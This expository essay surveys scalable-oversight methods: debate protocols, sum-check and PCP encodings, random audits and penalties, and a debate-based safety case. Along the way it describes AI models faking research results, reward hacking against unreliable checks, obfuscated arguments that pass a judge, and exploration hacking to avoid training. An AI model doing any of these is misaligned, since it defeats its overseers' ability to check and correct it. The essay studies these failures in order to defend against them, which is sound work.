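The budget is an unstable case. Leaving aside errors that cancel out, the total is right only if all four subtotals are right, so ρ equals the branching factor, 4. Suppose the budget is correct but the estimator gives it a 100% chance of being wrong. The estimator can remain consistent by giving each subtotal a 1/4 chance of being wrong, each group below that 1/16, and so on down to 1/1,024 for a single line. When the judge looks up one line and finds it correct, the estimate for that line is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the designers had set the stakes for ρ = 2, an honest prover should earn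 at least 1/64, but here it earns only 1/1,024.

Setting the stakes for ρ = 4 restores the guarantee but not the reduction in oversight, because the honest prover is then guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1,024 debates, the same number as with an opponent who picks branches at random.

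#### What the theorem says

The theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the prover's reward. A prover that tells the truth, can answer every subclaim itself and uses only ρ-stable steps receives at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits that prover's average reward across questions to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that a larger estimator can make smaller. A prover that is right 70 percent of the time can therefore be held to 70 percent of the amount guaranteed to an honest one, plus η.

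The second promise doesn't depend on stability. If a dishonest prover uses an unstable argument, the estimator can still defeat it. But an honest prover that has only an unstable argument also loses, because the protocol has no way to distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. It addresses the risk of accepting obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't solve the other half of the problem Barnes and Christiano described, which was how to accept long, fragile arguments that are sound.

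At the training equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95 percent for ε = 1 percent. The conditions are strict, since honest provability and stability may each fail on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions. With the same ε, ρ = 2 and five levels, that is one question in 6,400. The equilibrium also assumes that the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then responds, so developers should update the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

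The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. Its size in the theorem includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, because it assigns a probability to every combination of answers. This factor is 4,096 with four subclaims, but 2⁹⁰⁰ with 300 studies. The size also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than the honest prover's reward. For deep trees, the formula therefore grows more slowly than the tree itself only when ρ² is less than q, so with four branches ρ must be below 2.

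These are upper limits, and a trained model might do well with much less. But the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, and those corrections require the true answers, which nobody has. The July 2026 version corrects the first preprint's definition of stability, which made the main theorem false.

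Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Some depend on every step, as mathematical proofs do, and software can check these. Others rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and these may have stable arguments. The question of whether a large program is free of security holes seems to fit neither group, because one bad line can decide the answer and most programs have no complete formal proof.

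### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the estimator and the prover, with larger models as the judge. The questions were multiple-choice questions about long passages, taken from the QuALITY dataset. Neither role improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The main runs used models with 1 billion parameters, and versions with 3 billion and 8 billion did no better.

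Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their transcripts also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak. In one, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it had the passage. Guan and Hou didn't build any arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscation. Ordinary debate has had better results in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training made models less likely to win a judge's approval with wrong answers to maths problems, though this experiment didn't test obfuscation either.

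### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same aim without probability estimates. The prover lists its subclaims and says which are true. The prover loses if the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion.

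Suppose the prover says that 200 of 300 studies support a drug, when most of them don't. At least 50 of the 200 claims must then be false, so an opponent who doesn't know which ones are false can pick one at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If each study rests on 300 pieces of evidence in the same way, the tree has 90,000 leaves, but a random path still ends at a false leaf at least one time in 16. Checking 47 random paths gives at least a 95 percent chance of catching the lie.

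In general, checking one path catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate and rejects the same fragile arguments. For example, if a prover says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake among the 50 would reverse the majority, so the prover loses even if the claim is true, unless the designers allow a ρ of 50.

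Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the judge and opponent can learn about the leaves only by looking them up, and want to be right with probability 1 − ε whether the answer is true or false, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ lookups between them. For the budget, with ρ = 4 and an error rate of 5 percent, that is 922 of the 1,024 lines. The count includes the opponent's work, so it is consistent with the debate in which an opponent who had already added up all the invoices led the judge to the false line in five choices.

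This turns the conclusion of Barnes and Christiano into a theorem for one model of debate. An opponent who knows no more than the lookups reveal can't beat a well-weighted random search. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Li and colleagues note that classical proof systems get further by using the internal structure of the computation they check, but think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement. They leave open whether an opponent with the same abilities as the prover could exploit the prover's own limits.

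## Encodings that make a single error visible almost anywhere

The limit that Li and colleagues proved applies when an overseer can learn about the leaves only by looking them up. When the whole computation consists of arithmetic or logic, complexity theorists can do better by rewriting it as polynomials, so that a single error changes almost every value the overseer might ask for. A few random checks are then enough to catch the error, even if nobody knows where it is.

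### Comparing two lists with one number

Suppose the department and its bank each have a list of the budget's 1,024 amounts and want to know whether the lists are identical. If the lists differ in only one line, comparing a random line has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the difference. Instead, each side can use its amounts as the coefficients of a polynomial, a₁ + a₂x + a₃x² + … + a₁₀₂₄x¹⁰²³. They agree on a random value of x, evaluate their polynomials there and compare the results. They do all the arithmetic modulo a prime near one billion, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

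If the lists differ, the difference between their polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 1,023, which is zero for at most 1,023 values of x. The results therefore match by accident only about once in a million tries. Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* calls this Reed-Solomon fingerprinting and also gives a version for several variables, the Schwartz-Zippel lemma. Under this lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d divided by the number of values each variable can take.

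Each side still has to read its own list. An overseer who has a claimed total but no list of true amounts needs a method in which the prover does most of the computation.

### The sum-check protocol

In the sum-check protocol, a prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over all inputs in which every variable is 0 or 1. Take g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the correct sum is 16, but suppose the prover claims 17.

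The verifier first asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in X. The correct answer is 4X + 6, which equals 6 at X = 0 and 10 at X = 1. These add up to 16, so sending this polynomial would contradict the prover's claim of 17. The prover can send 5X + 6 instead, which gives 6 and 11. The verifier confirms that these add up to 17, then picks a random X from 0 to 100 and makes the prover justify the polynomial's value there.

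The false polynomial equals the true one only at X = 0. The verifier picks 0 with probability 1/101, in which case the prover escapes detection because its remaining claim is true. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim, and the same thing happens with y. The table shows a run in which the verifier picks X = 7 and Y = 20.

| Step | Prover's claim | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all inputs | 17 | 16 |
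| Sum over y, as a polynomial | 5X + 6 | 4X + 6 |
| Its value at X = 7 | 41 | 34 |
| g(7, Y), as a polynomial | 21Y + 10 | 14Y + 10 |
| Its value at Y = 20 | 26 | 88 |

The verifier computes g(7, 20) itself, gets 88 and rejects the claim. No other choice of polynomials would give the prover better odds. The verifier accepts only polynomials of degree at most 1, and two different straight lines meet at most once. The prover therefore escapes detection with probability at most 1/101 in each round, and at most 2/101 overall.

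An ordinary random path through this sum would catch the error much less often. The prover would claim that the halves are 6 and 11, then split the 11 into 4 and 7, and the path would reach the false 7 with probability 1/4. Sum-check gives the verifier 101 branches at each level instead of two, and the prover can keep at most one of them free of error. Two of the branches are the ordinary halves, and the other 99 values of X don't correspond to anything in the original sum.

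Katz proves in *ZK Proofs*, a set of lecture slides, that the chance of missing a false sum is at most the variables' degrees added together, divided by the size of the number system. A sum over 100 variables, each of degree 3, has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Working modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the verifier would miss a false sum less than once in a thousand trillion tries, with only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

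That last evaluation is easy only if the terms come from a short formula, and the budget has none. If the budget's lines are numbered with ten binary digits, a polynomial in ten variables can give the right amount at every line. But the polynomial's value at a random point is a weighted sum of all 1,024 amounts, so the overseer would have to read every invoice to compute it.

Cryptography removes part of this work. ZKProof (2020), a group that promotes standards for such proofs, explains that researchers have combined sum-check with commitments to make the proofs much shorter. The prover commits to the polynomial in advance and later proves its value at the random point. For the budget, this would guarantee that the amounts on the prover's list add up to the reported total, but not that they match the invoices.

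### Following one claim through a circuit

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) used sum-check to verify long computations. They arrange the computation as a circuit with layers of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. For each layer i, a polynomial Vᵢ gives the output of every gate in it. Each layer depends on the next one down according to this formula:

Vᵢ(z) = Σ over a, b of [add(z, a, b) × (Vᵢ₊₁(a) + Vᵢ₊₁(b)) + mult(z, a, b) × Vᵢ₊₁(a) × Vᵢ₊₁(b)]

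Here add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates a and b, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. These functions also have polynomial versions, so the verifier can ask about points that aren't gates.

The prover starts with a claim about the output. Since the output is a sum over the layer below, sum-check reduces the claim to the values of the next polynomial at two random points. To avoid doubling the number of claims at every layer, the prover states the polynomial's values along the line through the two points, and the verifier picks a random point on that line, which leaves one claim for the next layer. At the bottom, the verifier computes the value from the input data.

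Like the random descent through a decomposition tree, this one checks one claim at each level, but it is very unlikely to miss an error because a single wrong gate changes its layer's polynomial at almost every point. For a circuit with about a trillion gates in 1,000 layers, working modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of missing a false output is less than one in a trillion. The verifier doesn't need an opponent to find the faulty gate, so a prover gains nothing by hiding it among the others.

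Chen and colleagues state that the prover's work grows polynomially with the number of gates, while the verifier's work grows with the length of the data plus the number of layers, times factors that grow only slowly with the size of the circuit. The circuit needs regular wiring that a short program can describe. The method saves the most work when a modest amount of data goes through a very long calculation. It saves little for the budget, because reading the invoices is nearly all the work.

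### Proofs that need only a few random checks

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem does something similar to sum-check, but with a written proof instead of many rounds of questions. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) states it as PCP(log n, 1) = NP. The theorem covers any claim with a polynomial-length proof that a computer can check efficiently. The prover can rewrite that proof so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of its bits, however long it is. The verifier chooses those bits by flipping coins, and the number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the claim's length.

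The verifier always accepts a correctly written proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written. Twenty independent checks would all accept a false claim at most about once in a million tries. The prover must finish writing before the verifier picks which bits to read, as with any check of a single branch.

Irit Dinur's relatively simple proof of the theorem, published in 2007, uses a method called gap amplification. Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a network of points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The network has a million lines, and every colouring breaks the rule on at least one. If the prover's colouring breaks it on exactly one, checking one line at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault.

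Dinur's method raises that share in rounds. It first rearranges the network so that short walks along its lines spread out quickly. At each point, the prover then has to record the colours of that point and of all the points within a few steps. A new check picks a short random walk, compares the records at its two ends and examines the lines they cover. Many walks pass near the bad line, so a larger share of the new checks fail. If the prover tries to hide the fault by giving one point different colours in different records, many of those records will contradict each other.

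These records are larger than single colours and take longer to read, so the last part of each round encodes them again to let each check read only a few bits. Each round at least doubles the share of checks that fail, while the network grows by a fixed factor. If one check in a million fails at the start, at most twenty rounds raise that to a fixed share that does not depend on the size of the network.

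### Judging a debate from a few sound bites

Condon and colleagues extend the idea to debate. They imagine a voter who has time for only a few random sound bites from two candidates, and prove that these are enough to judge the debate if the candidates use the right format.

A judge who read only the end of an ordinary debate could miss a debater misquoting an earlier move. In Condon and colleagues' format, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. In every round, a player writes out a tree with its replies to all the valid challenges so far. An honest player may add to its tree but never changes what it has already written there.

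The verifier first reads the last two trees, one from each player. If both follow the rules, they share exactly one path. If this path sets every variable, the verifier evaluates the formula and declares the winner. If the path is too short, a player has stalled, perhaps by changing earlier replies. The verifier then picks a random earlier round and compares it with the round before it and with the final trees.

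A cheating player passes this test only in rounds where the shared path gets longer. With n variables, that can happen at most n − 1 times before the path is complete. In a debate of g rounds, a false claim therefore survives with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). For 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, this is just under 10 percent. The debate is long and repetitive so that cheating in one place leaves evidence in most of the others.

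A round may still be very long, so the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different messages differ in many places. One player adds a final round with a checkable proof for every random choice the verifier might make. Each proof shows that the verifier would have accepted after reading the chosen rounds in full, or that the opponent encoded a move badly. The verifier picks one of these proofs and reads a few bits of it, along with a few bits of the moves it refers to. The player can write all the proofs because the verifier flips few enough coins that the number of possible choices is polynomial.

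The opponent doesn't need to be skilful. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon and colleagues (1993) replaced one debater with a player who makes random moves. They proved that such debates can still decide every problem in PSPACE, again with a verifier who reads only a fixed number of bits. Random choices do badly in an ordinary tree, but with a suitable encoding, random questions can replace an opponent who knows where the error is.

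The encoded debates also don't need to be extremely long. Drucker shows in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that their length can be nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that defines the original debate.

### Why the method doesn't work directly on human judgement

In the sum-check example, the verifier asked about X = 7 even though x could only be 0 or 1. This worked because the formula 2xy + x + 3 has a value at 7. Suppose instead that x chooses between two clauses of a contract, and we want to add up a lawyer's risk ratings for them. The contract has no clause 7, and a lawyer asked to imagine one would have no reason to give a rating that fits the other two.

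The overseer could define the answer at 7 by drawing a straight line through the lawyer's two real answers, but would need both to do it. For a contract with 1,024 clauses, the overseer would need all 1,024 answers, just as the random point in the budget required every invoice.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove a version of this limit in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. They consider computations of t steps that can query a random function, whose answers follow no pattern. A single prover can convince a verifier of the result of every such computation only if the number of queries the verifier makes grows in proportion to t. This holds even if they exchange messages over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power. The proof changes the function in a way that reverses the result but that a verifier making so few queries is unlikely to detect.

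People tend to give similar answers about similar clauses, so human judgement isn't random. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that uses these regularities, but someone would have to describe them precisely enough to build a proof on them. Debate doesn't have this problem in principle. Chen and colleagues point out that two debaters can still decide every problem in PSPACE when the computation can consult a black box such as a person. The corresponding result for a single prover no longer holds in that setting.

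Chen and colleagues also show that if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier can check a whole computation with one question, even if a single wrong answer would change the result. The prover commits to one polynomial listing the questions and another listing the answers. The verifier picks a random point, learns the question and answer there, and asks the original source that question. One wrong answer on the list makes the polynomials inconsistent at almost every point.

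They suggest using this for computations that consult a large database, because a standard method turns any database into such a polynomial. Somebody still has to process the whole database to evaluate the polynomial at a new point. An overseer might also train a neural network to predict people's opinions and apply these methods to the network, which is possible because it consists of arithmetic. The proof would then guarantee what the network predicts, but the overseer would have to test separately whether the predictions match people's opinions.

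Encodings can still be used to check the formal part of a tree, as in Chen and colleagues' protocol with a hash tree. The same approach could verify all 341 additions in the budget at once. It would not check the 1,024 invoices, so a single false one would be as hard to find as before.

### Asking more people, or asking overlapping questions

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to put each question to several people, or in several wordings, which protects better against scattered mistakes than against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a contract passes only if a majority of eleven people approve each of its 100 clauses, and the prover reports all 1,100 verdicts. If everyone rejects one clause, the prover can make it pass by misreporting six verdicts. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one of the six, the overseer would have to check more than 400 randomly chosen verdicts. Asking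 one reliable person about every clause would take only 100 questions.

Adding more people wouldn't fix this, because the prover would still have to change only about half the verdicts on one clause, or roughly 0.5 percent of the total. The lie would be easier to find only if the prover's answer about that clause affected its answers to many other questions.

One encoding that Condon and colleagues use does this for strings of bits. It has one entry for every subset of the bits, recording whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. If two strings differ in any bit, exactly half the entries in their encodings differ. An overseer could use it by picking a random set of clauses and asking whether an odd number of them are unacceptable. A prover that lied about one clause would be wrong half the time. But a person would have to read about 50 clauses to check each answer, so two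 checks would take as much reading as the whole contract.

Overlapping groups have the same problem. Suppose the prover reports on 100 groups of ten clauses, arranged so that each clause appears in ten groups. If it lies about one clause, checking a random group finds the lie with probability 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for checking a random clause. But the person has to read ten times as many clauses, so the chance per clause read is the same. Gap amplification avoids the extra reading by encoding each larger check so that the verifier needs to read only a few bits of it. Nobody knows how to encode a lawyer's opinion of ten clauses so that reading a few words would reveal a mistake about any of them.

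Overlaps are more useful for finding contradictions. Software can do this without human effort by comparing what the prover wrote about the same clause in different groups, though a prover that tells the same lie in every group would pass. A second grouping can also restore context that the first one lost. In the budget, lines 17 and 803 charged for the same purchase but were in different blocks. Grouping the lines by supplier would put them together, and someone checking that group would have a good chance of noticing the duplicate.

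Chen and colleagues had not tested their protocols experimentally. Their open questions include which real oversight tasks are robust enough and whether redundancy can make others robust. Their robustness condition is closely related to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Li and colleagues show that if a combining step can tolerate any 5 percent of its answers being wrong, its ρ is at most about 20. An overseer who can't encode human judgements therefore still depends on arguments that hold despite some mistakes.

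*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks whether anyone can prove threshold theorems for arguments in ordinary language. In computing, such theorems show how to build a reliable computation from unreliable parts, usually assuming that the parts fail fairly independently. According to the agenda, people's biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges. If everyone makes the same mistake on 5 percent of questions, a majority vote will be wrong on at least those 5 percent, however many people vote. Most real arguments, according to the agenda, will probably also have at least one fragile step, such as the initial interpretation of the question, where a mistake could ruin everything that follows.

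## How random checks change what a model is rewarded for

Checking one random path through the budget finds a single false line only once in 1,024 tries, so it does little to help someone decide whether to approve that budget. The same check can still make false lines a losing strategy for a model that submits thousands of budgets, as long as the penalty for getting caught is large enough.

Suppose the model gains G whenever a false line goes unnoticed. If the overseer finds the line, the model gets nothing for it and pays a penalty F. With detection probability p, the lie earns (1 − p)G − pF on average. Setting this to zero gives the break-even penalty:

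F = G(1 − p)/p

For p = 1/1,024, the break-even penalty is 1,023 times the gain. Any larger penalty makes the lie unprofitable on average, although the model would still get away with 1,023 of every 1,024 lies. Better checks bring the penalty down quickly:

| Check | Chance of detection | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random path, one false line | 1/1,024 | 1,023 G |
| Ten random paths, one false line | about 1/103 | 102 G |
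| One path weighted by value, 2,500 entered as 12,500 | 1/160 | 159 G |
| One path weighted by value, fictitious purchase of 100,000 | 1/20 | 19 G |

A penalty large enough to deter one false line also deters many. If there are k false lines worth G each, checking one random path finds one of them with probability k/1,024. The break-even penalty is therefore (1,024 − k)G, which falls as k rises.

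The larger the penalty, the more an honest model loses when the overseer makes a mistake. Suppose the overseer would misread ten of the 1,024 invoices, so about 1 percent of random paths through a correct budget end in a false alarm. With a penalty of 1,023G, an honest model loses about 10G per budget on average. A dishonest model loses that too, so honesty is still better than lying, but refusing to submit a budget may be better than either.

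### Rare checks and large penalties

Economists have studied the same trade-off in law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, considers offenders who care only about their average outcome. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment doesn't change their behaviour, but it saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily. Becker also cites data on seven felonies in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. He interprets this as a sign that offenders like risk, and someone who likes risk would accept a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing 1,023G.

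Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that offenders keep their gains when caught, which makes the break-even fine G/p, or 1,024G for the single false line. They point out that no fine can exceed what the offender owns. If deterrence requires a larger fine, some people will offend whatever fine the state sets.

For a model, the equivalent limit is the range of rewards that training can use. Suppose the largest possible penalty is 19G, and each check covers a whole budget and always finds a lie. The overseer then has to check at least 5 percent of budgets. An overseer who can check only 1 percent would deter no lies by spreading the checks evenly, but could check 5 percent of the budgets from a fifth of the departments, which is enough to deter lies about those. The model could still lie about the other four-fifths without penalty if it could tell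 which they were. Polinsky and Shavell mention a similar argument for concentrating tax audits on part of the population.

If everything gets the maximum penalty, a model also has less reason to keep a lie small. Polinsky and Shavell give this loss of marginal deterrence as one argument for setting some fines below the maximum.

When the penalty for lying is capped, a reward for honesty can make up for part of the shortfall. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) shows that under very general conditions a tax authority should audit some returns at random and reward taxpayers it finds were truthful. If a clean check earns the model a bonus R, lying is unprofitable when p(F + R) is greater than (1 − p)G. A penalty of 9G and a bonus of 10G therefore deter lying as well as a penalty of 19G. But a training method that limits the whole range of rewards also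 limits the bonus.

All this assumes the overseer sticks to the chosen rate of checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats the auditor as a player with its own costs and rewards, and finds what economists call the paradox of penalties. Suppose a check costs the auditor 1 and catching a lie is worth 50. If the model lies more than 2 percent of the time, the auditor does best to check everything, and if the model lies less than that, to check nothing. In equilibrium the model lies 2 percent of the time whatever the penalty, and raising the penalty from 19G to 99G only lowers the rate of checking from 5 percent to 1 percent. In laboratory experiments the paper cites, people did inspect less when punishments rose, but offenders responded to the punishments more than this theory predicts. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the rate in advance and having software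 choose what to check.

Some evidence suggests that partial checks can discipline AI agents. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a simulated trading firm where a trader justifies its trades with structured claims and a risk manager audits 30 percent of the trades. When the manager verified only a small random sample of the claims in each audit, the results stayed close to those of full audits. The paper suggests that the threat of a check deterred false claims throughout the trader's report. But 30 percent is far higher than 1 in 1,024, so this doesn't show that very rare checks would work.

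### Paying for the right answer

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) describes a payment rule that makes the true answer the most profitable one without using a tree. The prover sends only its answer. The verifier looks at one random case and pays an amount that depends on the answer and that case.

Suppose a model reports how many of the 1,024 lines are for travel. The overseer converts this count into a share y, picks one line at random, and pays

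2 − 2(b − y)²

where b is 1 if the line is for travel and 0 if it isn't. This is Brier's rule, a formula for scoring forecasts, with a constant added to keep the payment from being negative. If the true share is t, reporting y earns 2(y − t)² less on average than reporting t, so the true count is the only best answer. The table shows the payments when 256 lines are for travel.

| Reported count | Payment if the line is for travel | Payment if it isn't | Average payment |
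|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 256 (true) | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.625 |
| 257 | 0.878 | 1.874 | 1.624998 |
| 512 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The check almost never exposes a false count, because one travel line rules out only a count of zero. The overseer relies on the incentive the reward creates rather than on evidence that the count is right.

Azar and Micali use the rule to count the solutions of a logical formula, a problem that ordinary one-message proofs can't handle under standard assumptions. With a fixed number of rounds, paying the prover makes it possible to solve a hierarchy of counting problems. With polynomially many rounds, payment no longer gives an advantage, because interactive proofs with and without it can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE.

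The third row of the table shows the weakness, which is that an error of one line lowers the model's payment by only about two-millionths of a unit. For a formula with 100 variables, being off by one lowers it by 2/2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) warns that when the loss is this small, a prover may do no work and return a default answer. The usual measure is the utility gap, the amount a prover loses by misleading the verifier. According to *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018), this gap grows in proportion to the payment. For an error of one travel line to lower the payment by a full unit, the overseer would need a maximum payment of about a million units.

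Several rounds of questions make the problem worse, because a prover might lie in an early round to get more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the payments so much from one round to the next that no later gain can make up for even the smallest loss from lying now. For counts out of 1,024, with payments scaled to fall between 0 and 1, the second round would pay about a millionth as much as the first, and the third about a trillionth as much as the first.

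### Learning from rare penalties

Azar and Micali note that their prover can be any process whose output maximises the expected payment, not only a person who wants money. Reward-based training aims to produce roughly this kind of process. But the theory assumes the process has already found the maximum, while a model in training has to find it from the rewards it happens to receive.

A random check can give the right reward on average. Suppose a developer wants to subtract 1 point for every false line in a 1,024-line budget but can check only one line, chosen at random. Subtracting 1,024 points if that line is false gives the same average penalty, which makes it an unbiased estimate of the full penalty. But for a budget with one false line, the penalty has an average of 1 point and a standard deviation of about 32. The model would have a 38 percent chance of submitting 1,000 such budgets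 without a penalty. If the false lines also increased the model's reward, training would reinforce them throughout those 1,000 budgets.

Rewards under Brier's rule are noisy too. The same squared formula could score the budget's average line against one random invoice, which would give the model a reason to report the correct total. But an error of 10,000 in the total changes the average line by less than 10. If the amounts have a standard deviation of 2,000, it would take about 168,000 checks for the average loss from this error to be as large as the random variation in that average.

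Common training methods also shrink very large penalties. In GRPO, a method for training language models, the developer samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. If seven of eight answers get 0 and the eighth gets a penalty, the eighth scores −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,023. An uncaught cheating answer that earns 1 while the other seven earn 0 scores +2.6, so the overseer would have to catch more than half of such answers to discourage them. If the overseer only cancels the reward of a caught answer, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from the catch.

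*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested how to spend a limited number of reliable checks when models can fool a less reliable one. Its method, which worked in both test environments, was to penalise answers caught cheating instead of only cancelling their reward, and to start with the groups where the fewest answers passed the less reliable check. An uncaught cheat gains most in those groups, because the scoring rule gives a single passing answer out of eight +2.6 but gives each of seven passing answers only +0.4.

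The paper also tested unbiased corrections, which scale up the result of each random check to stand for the unchecked answers. These could suppress cheating equally well, but in one environment their randomness made the model answer correctly less often. In both environments, the reliable check used few resources. The method hasn't yet been tested with checks that use many resources or are sometimes wrong, which are the kind an overseer with a large tree has.

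### Checking one level at a time

Iterated amplification avoids rare penalties by giving the model a target answer for every question it trains on. Christiano and colleagues sample a question from any level of the tree and expand it by one level, using the current model's answers to the subquestions, instead of following a path to the bottom. To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate how a person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

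In the budget example, the sampled question might be how much lines 257–512 cost in total. The model gives subtotals for four smaller parts of that block, someone adds them, and the model is trained to report that sum when asked about the whole block.

The model starts training by answering at random, so the four subtotals are nonsense at first, and nobody checks them. But some of the sampled questions are about single lines, which a person can answer from an invoice. The model learns those first, and adding up its answers then gives correct sums for groups of four lines. It learns those sums next, then the sums for groups of sixteen, and so on up to the total.

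This works only if the developer samples questions from every level, including all the subquestions. If the samples never included single lines, a model that doubled every figure would pass every addition check. The proportions also matter. If the developer samples all 1,365 nodes with equal probability, only one question in 1,365 will be about the total, on average. A model that always got the total wrong and everything else right would then have an error rate of only 0.07 percent.

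A small chance of error at each node also adds up across the tree. If the model has an independent 0.1 percent chance of error at each node, the chance that all 1,365 nodes are right is 0.999¹³⁶⁵, or about 26 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require an error rate of about one in 27,000 nodes.

A single model answers every question, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. With the same average error rate of 0.1 percent, all the errors could fall in one budget out of a thousand, or every budget could have at least one. A developer who measures only the average over nodes can't tell these cases apart.

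### When a low average error rate is enough

A low average error rate is enough when no small group of errors can do much harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition that Christiano proposed in 2021 and called low stakes. Let L be the most harm any single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything at stake.

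With a perfect training signal, continued training could then keep the total loss relative to an ideally behaved model within a constant multiple of Lk√T, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Ignoring the constant, if L is $1,000 and k is 50, the bound is $50 per decision after a million decisions and $5 after a hundred million. The model can still behave badly whenever it meets a new kind of task, but retraining will correct it before the damage gets large.

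Real training signals miss some errors. If the signal fails on 0.1 percent of decisions, the bound rises by 0.1 percent of L, or 1 dollar per decision. More training of the same kind doesn't reduce that increase.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues use this condition in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example model does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. A separate copy, which can't run code, answers the developers' questions.

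The developers train the model with debate, and Buhl and colleagues have prover-estimator debate in mind. The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | The models tried every strategy that would have earned much more |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong in only a small share of cases | A protocol that resists obfuscated arguments, and human judgements without large systematic errors |
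| The share of wrong answers stays small after deployment | Continued training on debates about the model's actual work |
| The setting can tolerate that share | Serious harm takes many bad actions |

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. A debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Random checks don't help, because they can reward or penalise only what the model does. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that the frozen debater wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap.

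The second claim is only about the average. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that expands every branch of the tree and asks a simulated judge about each one. They want a debate along one path to give nearly the same answers as this full process, which must itself be right about most questions. The full process could be wrong if the judges share a bias, or if research judgement learned from many examples doesn't break down into checkable steps.

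For the third claim, debates evaluate every action the model takes, and the developers retrain it at regular intervals. The finished paper gets a stricter test, since the developers use it only if it passes n separate debates. If each debate had an independent 10 percent chance of passing a false paper, three debates would pass one false paper in a thousand. But a false claim that exploits a weakness in the judge could pass any number of debates.

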